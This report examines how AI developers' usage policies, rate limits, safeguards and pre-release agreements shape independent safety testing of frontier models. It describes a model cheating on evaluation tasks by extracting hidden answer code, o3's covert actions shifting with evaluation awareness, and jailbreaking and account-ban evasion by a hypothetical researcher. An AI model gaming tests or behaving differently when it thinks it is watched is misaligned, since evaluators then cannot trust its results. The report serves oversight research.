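# How AI companies' access terms affect which models get independent safety tests

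## How outsiders get to test an AI model

Access terms are the contractual and technical conditions under which an AI developer lets other people use or examine its models. They include usage policies, caps on the number of requests, programs for researchers and private agreements with chosen testers. Most leading models run only on computers the developer controls, so outsiders have to accept such terms before they can check a model for danger. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies increasingly cite outside results to persuade governments and the public that a model is safe enough to release. It therefore matters whether the terms steer testing toward some developers and away from others.

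In an independent safety test, a person or organization outside the developer examines a model and reaches their own conclusions. The test may measure what a malicious user could do with the model, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it behaves when it works unsupervised. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) ran such a test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests it lacked the usual guardrails. METR used both through an API, which lets software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering.

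METR then gave the model software tasks of varying length and estimated its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours (with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours) if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It still concluded, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review changed none of the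 conclusions, but it told readers not to mistake the exercise for formal oversight.

### Who does the testing

Few organizations run independent safety tests on AI models. METR, a nonprofit, is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, although it uses free tokens (the units of text by which providers measure use) from several of them. Transluce, also a nonprofit, studies model behaviors such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.

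The best-known government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings, which no private group could arrange alone.

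Specialist firms have narrower expertise. Irregular worked with AISI to study how a larger token budget raises models' success at cyber tasks, and Goodfire analyzes the internal workings of neural networks. University researchers and unpaid volunteers also test models, mostly with the same access as the public.

Not all outside work for a developer is an independent test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry association, describes outsiders who check the company's own evaluations, outsiders who apply their own methods, and outsiders who lend expertise for the company's internal use. The last group may do valuable work without telling the public anything about the model. Goodfire's current project at OpenAI is a borderline case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its own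 researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

### The five access routes

An access route is the way an evaluator reaches a model. The five routes in use range from one where the developer has no control after releasing the model to one where it approves each person who tests it.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then download and test this open-weight model without asking permission. Evaluators can query the model, look inside it and retrain it, which is called white-box access. They can also keep the same copy indefinitely, so others can repeat their tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations and labels the reports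 on DeepSeek and Qwen models, from China, "No company involvement". AISI and CAISI have jointly assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3. However, testing starts only on the day of release, when nobody can recall the weights. Evaluators also can't learn from the weights alone what data the developer trained on or what its own safety tests found.

Anyone who creates an account and accepts the usage policy can use a closed model through its public product or API. The developer controls this access through the wording of the policy and can later suspend the account. Evaluators see what customers see, which is the model's output after any filtering. Charnock and colleagues point out that a released product's safeguards can hide the underlying model's capabilities, and that rate limits may prevent evaluators from running enough trials for a statistically significant result. This access, too, begins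 only at release, and it ends when the developer retires the model.

In a researcher access program, the developer invites applications, selects applicants by its own criteria, and gives them credits or extra access. The models offered are usually already on sale, so these programs mainly reduce the cost of testing and do little for evaluators who want to find problems before a model's public release.

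Outsiders usually get to test a model before its release through a private agreement with the developer, like the one behind METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer picks the evaluator, the version of the model and the dates. The Frontier Model Forum's report treats timing and depth as the developer's choice and advises giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. Evaluators can still get far more access than the public does. NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. One such version is the helpful-only model, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. This helps testers because when a model refuses a task, they can't be sure whether the model was capable of it. Some agreements also cover models other than upcoming releases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI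 all gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

Developers can also refuse testing. In Britain, testing before release is voluntary, and the country's AI minister has defended that system while declining to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (August 2026). In September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI for testing, though it had given comparable US organizations access, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

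Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that embedding is necessary because a test of the finished version comes too late to catch these risks. Under the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December 2026 to study a handful of models and a large number of records from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access.

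On the four routes that go through the developer, an evaluator can generally see more only by accepting more of the developer's control. Developers have legitimate reasons for this control, since someone with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a real cyberattack, and deep access can expose trade secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as test questions that lose their value once they leak. Downloaded weights are the exception, because they allow the deepest technical examination without the developer's permission. A developer that publishes its weights may therefore get thorough testing without running a program or signing an agreement, while a rival with closed models gets tests of similar depth only if it agrees to them.

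### Coverage and skew

Comparing developers takes a measure. Coverage is the share of a developer's major models that received at least one published independent safety test in a given period:

coverage = major models with at least one published independent test ÷ all major models in the period

Suppose a hypothetical developer, Alder, releases five major models in a year. Outsiders publish tests of three. A government institute tests a fourth but keeps the result private, and nobody tests the fifth. Alder's coverage is 3/5, or 60%. Ten more reports on the same three models would leave it at 60%, but publishing the institute's result would raise it to 80%. Coverage also depends on which models count as major. If two untested minor updates were counted, it would fall to 3/7, or about 43%. Because the numbers are small, a single report can change coverage a lot, so modest differences between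 developers mean little.

Coverage also doesn't measure how good the tests were. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts, which are access to the model itself, information about it, and time, and a test can be limited in any of the three. Birch, a second invented developer, also releases five models. It signs no agreements, but academics test all five through the public API and publish all their results. Alder's four tests all took place under private agreements that gave testers helpful-only models and several weeks to work.

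| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Major models | 5 | 5 |
| Models that outsiders tested | 4 | 5 |
| Models that outsiders tested in a helpful-only version | 4 | 0 |
| Models with a published test | 3 | 5 |
| Coverage | 60% | 100% |

Birch leads on whether outsiders test its models but trails badly on how deeply they test them. A reader who wanted to know whether these models could help someone build a weapon would learn more from Alder's three published reports than from Birch's five, because the academics could not see what Birch's models can do without their safeguards. Birch leads again on publication, because one of Alder's four results was never published.

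A company with no published results from AISI or CAISI may have had anywhere from none to all of its models tested by them. In January 2026 a British parliamentarian asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests or has access to, and that AISI aims to publish where commercial and security sensitivities allow (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). CAISI's announcement of its 40-odd evaluations doesn't break them down by developer.

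A gap between two developers in coverage, depth or publication is a skew only if a difference in risk does not explain it. Evaluators have limited staff and should spend their time where the danger is greatest. According to a summary by the trade association techUK (2024), AISI's early stated policy was to choose models by the estimated risk of their harmful capabilities, taking account of how accessible they were. If Birch's models were far weaker than Alder's, a lighter check of Birch would be sensible.

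This standard is hard to apply. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An evaluator might give them lower priority because they trail closed models, or higher priority because anyone can download them and train the safeguards away. Another difficulty is that estimates of a model's risk come partly from tests, so a model may look safe only because nobody has examined it.

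Even a real skew may have causes other than access terms. Evaluators may prefer famous models, lack the money for a large test, or never have asked a particular developer for access. The terms are responsible only if evaluators would have tested more of the less-tested developer's models, tested them more deeply, or published more had that developer offered the same terms as its better-tested rival. The question is whether differences in access terms cause differences in coverage, depth or publication that differences in risk do not explain.

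AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had taken part in Anthropic's earlier pre-release testing. Given that history, AISI probably didn't stay out because it lacked interest or thought the risk was low. ITPro attributes its absence to Anthropic's decision. US organizations did get access, so the decision may not have lowered Anthropic's test coverage. But it changed who could test the model before release, which a measure that counts only whether somebody published a test would miss.

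## What usage terms forbid and how they are enforced

Unlike AISI, most evaluators never negotiate with a developer. They open an account like any other customer and accept the terms of service, which are the contract, and the usage policy, which lists what the developer forbids. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out that anyone who breaks the usage policy also breaks the contract, so the developer may close the account or go to court. Developers wrote these rules mainly to stop malicious users, but safety testers often have to ask a model for something dangerous, as a malicious user would, to see how it responds.

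### The clauses

Two clauses in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, matter most to testers. Customers may not use OpenAI's services for "circumventing our safeguards" or for "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI doesn't define the second phrase. It appears in a long list of harmful uses that also includes breaking into other people's systems, so OpenAI may have meant using its models to probe other people's software uninvited. But the literal wording also covers a professor who checks whether ChatGPT gives out bomb recipes. In the same policy, OpenAI permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", provided nobody uses the results to train a rival model. A cautious reader might conclude that customers may run math benchmarks freely but may run safety tests only if OpenAI invites them to.

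Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, forbids users to bypass the guardrails in Anthropic's products without prior authorization from the company. Its examples include "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" and jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model does something it would normally refuse. The policy has no clause specifically against safety testing.

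Both companies also ban reverse engineering, or working out from the outside how a product functions. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users, extend the ban to its models' "underlying components." This could apply to a researcher who infers a model's hidden instructions from its answers. OpenAI's contract for businesses and API customers includes a similar ban. Anthropic's Commercial Terms of June 2025, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, forbid customers to reverse engineer the services or help anyone else do so.

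| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Date of current usage policy | November 20, 2026 | November 12, 2026 |
| Bypassing safeguards | Ban | Ban without prior authorization |
| Safety testing | Ban if "unsolicited" | No separate clause |
| Reverse engineering | Ban, in the terms of service | Ban, in the terms of service |
| Training on outputs | Ban for models meant as alternatives to OpenAI's | Ban for any AI model without prior authorization |
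| Publishing benchmark results | No ban in the usage policy | No ban in the usage policy |
| Possible exceptions for testers | Case-by-case approval of "specific partners" | Prior authorization, plus programs for cyber and life-science work |

The rules on outputs affect evaluators because many of them use one AI model to grade another's answers. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models to produce scores, labels or rankings that go into training a competing model, even if somebody else does the training. If an evaluator uses GPT-6.2 to grade an unreleased model from an OpenAI competitor and shares the scores, and the competitor then trains on them, the evaluator may have broken OpenAI's policy by doing a routine safety test.

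Other developers' rules differ mostly in the exceptions they offer. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI banned circumventing safety filters but let Google make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes. Its Gemini API terms also bar customers from developing competing models. xAI's January 2025 acceptable use policy let people circumvent safeguards if they belonged to an official red team (a group that attacks a system with its owner's consent) or otherwise had xAI's approval. According to ConductAtlas, the French developer Mistral warns that violations may lead to suspension or permanent termination and, where appropriate, a report to the authorities.

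Meta and DeepSeek have released models as downloadable weights, with licenses that set the terms of use. Meta's April 2025 policy for Llama 4 prohibited users from removing safety measures. Evaluators sometimes remove them, but Meta cannot monitor what people do with the model on their own computers. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT license, a short open-source license with almost no conditions, and expressly allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs.

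The closed developers' bans are very similar, so if outsiders test one of these companies much more than another, the wording of the bans probably explains little of the gap. Differences in how each company enforces its bans, or in how readily it grants exceptions, could explain more.

### Countries and owners

The terms bar some people from using the models at all. OpenAI's consumer terms prohibit use in, or for the benefit of, any country under a US embargo. They also prohibit dealings with people or entities under US sanctions. OpenAI requires its own review and approval for national security uses, so a defense ministry would need that approval before testing a model for military purposes.

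Anthropic maintains a list of supported regions and forbids users to give anyone access in violation of it. In September 2025 it extended the restriction to companies more than 50% owned by firms headquartered in an unsupported region, such as China. These companies may not use Claude, regardless of where they operate. A testing firm in Singapore that is majority-owned by a Chinese company therefore could not use Claude.

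Meta's terms for Llama 4 withheld the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their main place of business there. The weights were public, but a laboratory based there had no license to download them and run a safety test.

These restrictions affect who tests a model more than how many tests it gets. American and British evaluators can freely examine Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, but Chinese evaluators have no equivalent way to examine Claude. They would have to break Anthropic's terms to check whether Western testers had missed something.

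### One test, clause by clause

Suppose a university researcher wants to know how often Claude and GPT-6.2 refuse dangerous requests. She writes 200 such requests, on subjects such as malware and toxins, and sends them through each company's API. She uses the APIs because OpenAI's consumer terms forbid extracting output automatically, and Anthropic restricts automated access to its consumer products except for people using an API key.

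At OpenAI, this first step may already count as unsolicited safety testing. Her requests about toxins may also look like weapons development, which both companies prohibit. She isn't developing a weapon, but software that reads only her prompts can't detect that. The case is less clear at Anthropic, because she has asked for harmful output but has done so in plain language, without trying to bypass safeguards.

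Next she rewrites each refused request in 20 different ways to see whether the models still refuse. This is jailbreaking, which breaches both policies unless the companies have approved it. A test without this step would be of limited use, because real attackers keep trying after one refusal.

A safety researcher with thousands of model answers to grade might train a small model on some of them to separate refusals from compliance. Anthropic's ban on training with outputs covers any AI model, so she would need permission. OpenAI's ban covers only models intended as alternatives or substitutes for its own. Her grader probably falls outside that ban, although it might be seen as a substitute for the moderation tool OpenAI offers developers, which also sorts text into categories.

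Halfway through the run, Anthropic suspends her account, and she finishes on a colleague's. This is another breach, because users may not get around a ban by using another existing account or opening a new one. She then publishes her scores, which neither usage policy forbids. Posting the full transcripts is riskier, because OpenAI's training restrictions also cover evaluation outputs that somebody later supplies for training a rival model.

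In November Anthropic began to prohibit "sustained and needless" cruelty toward its models. The rule shouldn't trouble safety testers, even those who badger a model for hours. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement as exempting "model testing and research". The exemption isn't in the clause itself, so testers who read only the clause won't see it.

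She could have avoided most of these problems by asking each company first, but the company would then have known what she planned to test and could have refused. If it agreed, she would be testing with its permission, which is awkward for someone whose findings are supposed to be independent.

### From flag to ban

Enforcement usually starts with software. *Safety checks*, a guide for OpenAI's API customers, describes a classifier that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 to sort requests by risk. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organization's access to the model. A lab that shares one account could therefore lose access because of one member's experiment.

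A customer can reduce that danger by attaching an identifier to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can block that person instead of the whole organization. OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock an identifier. It may block identifiers for suspicious biological or chemical activity, so tests of some of the most serious risks are among the most likely to trigger a block. OpenAI may also hold back a response while it runs further checks.

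Staff may then review what the software flagged. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, the company considers the severity of a violation and any earlier ones before deciding on a penalty. OpenAI's help pages list attempts to bypass safety filters as a reason for a warning. A warning leaves the account open, a suspension limits access temporarily, and repeated violations can lead to permanent closure. The user can appeal at each stage through a link in the notice or an online form, but OpenAI doesn't promise to restore the account.

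Anthropic can now act if it suspects that a user may have violated its usage policy, according to a comparison of the September 2025 and current versions in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). The earlier version let Anthropic throttle, suspend or terminate access if it learned that a user had violated the policy. The possible responses now also include warnings and limits, though Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had already listed warnings.

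The change hurts testers because suspicion is a weak standard, and a few hundred requests about nerve agents will look suspicious. It also helps them, because a warning gives them a chance to explain themselves before they lose their accounts. The new policy also makes clear that a blocked request is not in itself a violation.

The last step is a legal claim. OpenAI's consumer terms send most disputes to private arbitration, but OpenAI can still ask a court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services. Longpre and colleagues identify two American laws that a developer might also invoke. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorized access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who break the technical locks on copyrighted works. It isn't settled how either law applies to a cleverly worded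 prompt.

Companies have used the first law against security researchers. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI similarly alleged that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. Longpre and colleagues give no example of an AI developer suing a safety researcher, so researchers have to estimate the risk of a lawsuit themselves.

### What researchers reported in 2024

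Longpre and 22 colleagues, many of whom tested models themselves, examined the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere in early 2024. Most of these companies' terms prohibited the techniques that researchers had been using to find flaws. Cohere was a partial exception because it allowed deliberate stress testing of its API if the tester reported any harmful output immediately and used it only to document the attack responsibly.

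The companies revealed little about enforcement. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when they blocked something, and the authors found an appeals process at only three companies, OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Meta and Anthropic promised some protection to security researchers but reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. The authors emailed OpenAI to ask how its research exemptions worked and got no reply.

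"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports account suspensions during public-interest research at four of the seven companies it covers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. It withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, which makes the cases hard for others to check. It does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and coauthor of the paper, who had shown that Midjourney's image generator would reproduce scenes from copyrighted films. Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, which cost Southen hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

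Besides lost accounts, the authors describe changes in how researchers worked. Some waited for others to try a method first, then copied whatever had gone unpunished. Others chose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or shared findings only with close contacts. If this was common, then as well as reducing the number of tests, the terms pushed testers away from the most serious risks.

The paper shows that some researchers were afraid, but it gives no basis for estimating how many. The authors drew these themes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they warn that the sample is skewed. It leaves out people who had chosen not to do safety research, had no access or feared legal liability. This could make the problem look smaller than it was, because the people the terms had deterred most were missing. It could also make the problem look larger, because the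 group was campaigning for [a promise not to punish good-faith testing]().

### What has changed since

OpenAI has loosened some of its restrictions on safety research and tightened others. In response to a draft of the 2024 paper, it extended its legal protection for security researchers to cover academic research on model safety. Its January 2024 usage policy also let people circumvent safeguards if OpenAI supported the work or if they followed its publication policy for research. The current version contains neither exemption, and the ban on unsolicited safety testing has been in place since at least October 2025, when OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) took effect.

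OpenAI now pays for some of the testing it otherwise restricts. Since March it has run a public bounty program for reports of safety and abuse problems that don't qualify as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). A researcher who stays within the program's scope can reasonably argue that OpenAI solicited the test, but anyone studying a problem outside it has a weaker case than a researcher had in early 2024.

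OpenAI's current policy also forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by circumventing safeguards. In September 2024, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had sent warnings to users who tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, who managed a bug bounty program for generative AI at Mozilla, complained that the warning got in the way of his safety work. Outside testers value that reasoning because it can show a model planning to deceive, and METR needed a private agreement to read it.

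Anthropic accommodates specialists mainly through two verification programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, that let customers apply for adjusted safeguards. Its policy also permits security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. This helps people who use Claude to test other software, but anyone who wants to try to bypass Claude's own refusals still needs authorization.

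Among the other companies in the 2024 paper, Meta relaxed one rule. Its Llama 2 license forbade using the model's outputs to improve other language models, but from Llama 3.1 onward Meta allowed this on certain conditions. Inflection largely left the field in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a 2025 policy brief on the paper, repeated that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers, but it relies on the original analysis and isn't new evidence about their terms.

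### When the tester is a competitor

The bans on building rival products cause particular trouble when one developer tests another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to their models for a joint safety exercise. Shortly afterward, Anthropic revoked another OpenAI team's API access, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Anthropic said OpenAI had violated its ban on using Claude to improve competing products.

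Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI would keep API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which Anthropic called standard industry practice. OpenAI described what it had been doing in similar terms, and said it was disappointed because its own API remained open to Anthropic. OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the joint exercise. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to have access in the future.

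So both companies accepted that safety testing should continue but disagreed about what counted as safety testing. It is hard for outsiders to tell safety testing from work on a competing model, because a developer that asks Claude a thousand questions about self-harm learns both how safe Claude is and how to improve its own model's answers. Anthropic's terms let Anthropic decide which purpose the customer had. A nonprofit with no product to sell is less exposed to this problem, unless it shares its results with a rival that wants to train on them.

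### Do the clauses deter testing?

Developers say they need these clauses to guard against people who mean harm. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. OpenAI defends its limits on training with its outputs by arguing that a model trained on them can gain dangerous capabilities without the original safeguards. If either company let anyone who claimed to be a researcher jailbreak its models, attackers would make the same claim. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from attackers is the hard part of any exemption. They propose that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals.

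The developers' argument is a better reason for having the clauses than for leaving them vague. OpenAI could ban jailbreaking for criminal purposes and still define "unsolicited safety testing", or tell academics which experiments it will tolerate. Doing so would help attackers little, since they ignore the policy anyway.

Another objection is that hardly anyone takes the clauses seriously. Longpre and colleagues themselves describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. They also found that most independent research concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models. The attention to Llama fits the idea that terms steer testing, because researchers could attack it on their own computers without risking an account. The attention to OpenAI's models fits much less well, because the company's terms forbade much of this work. Researchers did it anyway because the models were powerful, available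 through an API and used by millions of people.

Researchers can't count on lax enforcement continuing, however, because OpenAI's consumer terms state that failing to enforce a provision doesn't waive the right to enforce it later. Many researchers also need the same account for their other work, so even a small chance of losing it may deter them from a risky project. A graduate student without contacts at OpenAI has more reason to pick a safer topic than an established laboratory that has them and can probably get a mistaken suspension reversed.

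## How rate limits, filters and short deadlines limit a test

Even when researchers have permission to test a model, or simply haven't lost their accounts, the developer decides how fast they can send requests, which safeguards stay on, how much of the model's reasoning and inner workings they can see, and when their access ends. Most of these conditions can make a model look weaker or safer than it is.

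### Too few attempts

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens an account may use in a given time. It matters most in tests on long tasks, because one attempt at a software problem can use a million tokens. Evaluators also have to repeat each task, because models behave differently from one attempt to the next.

Suppose a test has 500 tasks, the evaluator wants 10 attempts at each, and each attempt uses 1 million tokens:

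500 × 10 × 1,000,000 = 5 billion tokens

The test takes about 42 hours at 2 million tokens a minute and about 17 days at 200,000. An evaluator with the lower cap and only one week can make about 2,016 attempts, or four per task.

Now suppose she is looking for a rare failure, such as the model secretly sabotaging the code it is writing, and sees none. If the true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is roughly 3/n:

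- 5,000 attempts: 3/5,000 = 0.06%
- 2,016 attempts: 3/2,016 ≈ 0.15%

Neither test finds a failure, but the upper bound on the failure rate is two and a half times as high for the shorter test. If customers gave the model a million such tasks a day, the bounds would correspond to 600 failures a day for the longer test and about 1,500 for the shorter one.

Assuming independence is optimistic, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. If the model always did the same thing on a given task, ten attempts would give the evaluator no more information than one. She would in effect have 500 observations under either cap, and the bound would be 0.6%. The lower cap would then make no difference, but both of the earlier figures would be far too optimistic. Real tests fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence.

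Rate limits can also cause testers to miss abilities that an attacker with more time could find by trying repeatedly. If a model completes a hacking task one time in ten, testers have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one success in ten independent attempts, but only about a 34% chance in four.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that researchers often share a single rate-limited endpoint (the address to which their software sends requests) with other testers and quickly hit the cap. If three groups split the lower cap in the example equally, each would get 672 attempts a week, barely more than one per task. Axios doesn't say which developers make testers share an endpoint.

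### Refusals that hide ability

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. Either safeguard can keep an evaluator from finding out what the model can do, which matters if someone later breaks the safeguards or steals the weights.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report tests from both before and after they add safeguards. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to set off the filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

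OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests, so on that test alone they looked about equally safe. But o1 answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 45%, so a person who got past the safeguards would probably have learned more from o1. GPT-4o knew about as much as o1 and complied with half of the dangerous requests. These models are long out of date, but tests of current models have the same problem.

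Switching off the outer layer can also expose a weakness in the inner one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes biological risk tests on several configurations of the same model. One had the biological classifiers off, a "railfree" one had no biological safeguards in either layer, and others had the full safeguards customers would get. With only the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. The fully protected versions refused every time, so an evaluator who had only those would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without the classifiers.

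### Hidden reasoning and internals

Evaluators describe access by how much of the model they can examine or change. In the classification Charnock and colleagues use, black-box access means sending inputs to a model and examining its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals and some ability to change the model. Evaluators might see log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token was under the model, or fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. White-box access gives full access to the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, and to the gradients, which show how small changes to the model would alter its output. It also lets evaluators choose the fine-tuning objective.

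*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classifies access differently. It counts the chain of thought as grey-box access and puts helpful-only models and fine-tuning in a separate category, along with training data and internal documents. METR could read the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, so its test had grey-box access by this definition and black-box access by the other. A developer that advertises "grey-box testing" should therefore say exactly what access it provided.

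An evaluator who can't read a model's reasoning may not know whether it failed at a task or deliberately held back. She also can't tell whether it behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested (evaluation awareness). Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, where Brundage works, describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators with ordinary access can't repeat the experiment because they can't edit a model's reasoning.

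Reading the chain of thought doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. With a newer technique, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. These figures are estimates, since the techniques infer what a model represents and can be wrong. But if they are roughly right, an outsider who read only the reasoning would have missed most of the awareness.

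When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehavior increased somewhat. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to use this technique wherever a developer uses it internally. Apollo Research would benefit from such a rule, but its argument is sound. If a developer thinks its own tests need the technique, outsiders who test for the same behavior without it will produce weaker evidence.

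Grey-box access can partly make up for a low rate limit. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model answers "yes" to a short question can read the probability directly instead of asking a thousand times. This helps less with a task that takes thousands of steps, because the outcome depends on a long chain of choices.

### When the model changes during the test

An evaluator may not know which model produced her test results. Brundage and colleagues report that overloaded providers sometimes swap in a weaker version, or a quantized one (which stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run), without telling anyone. Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks in a test, but 30% of the attempts go to a substitute that solves only 20%. The evaluator will measure 48% and have no easy way to find out why.

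Providers also introduce new reasoning settings that break the evaluator's software, or update models halfway through a test, which can invalidate the earlier results. Some API bugs appear only after hours of testing, and very large, slow models may time out before they answer. Brundage and colleagues add that "crushingly low rate limits" make it harder to rerun whatever went wrong. They rely partly on their own experience and don't say how common each problem is or which providers cause it.

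Some of the changes companies make to a model between testing and release are deliberate and useful, as when OpenAI fixed the flaw that SecureBio had found. Others leave readers unsure whether a test result applies to the released model. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety evaluations. The summary it published with the model didn't mention these changes.

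### How long evaluators get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is an online list of the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Its compiler used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce it and only spot-checked the entries, so it may contain small errors. The table gives the list's main entries from September 2024 onward, plus SecureBio's dates for GPT-6.2 Astra.

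| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported testing period |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | 1 week or less |
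| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report |

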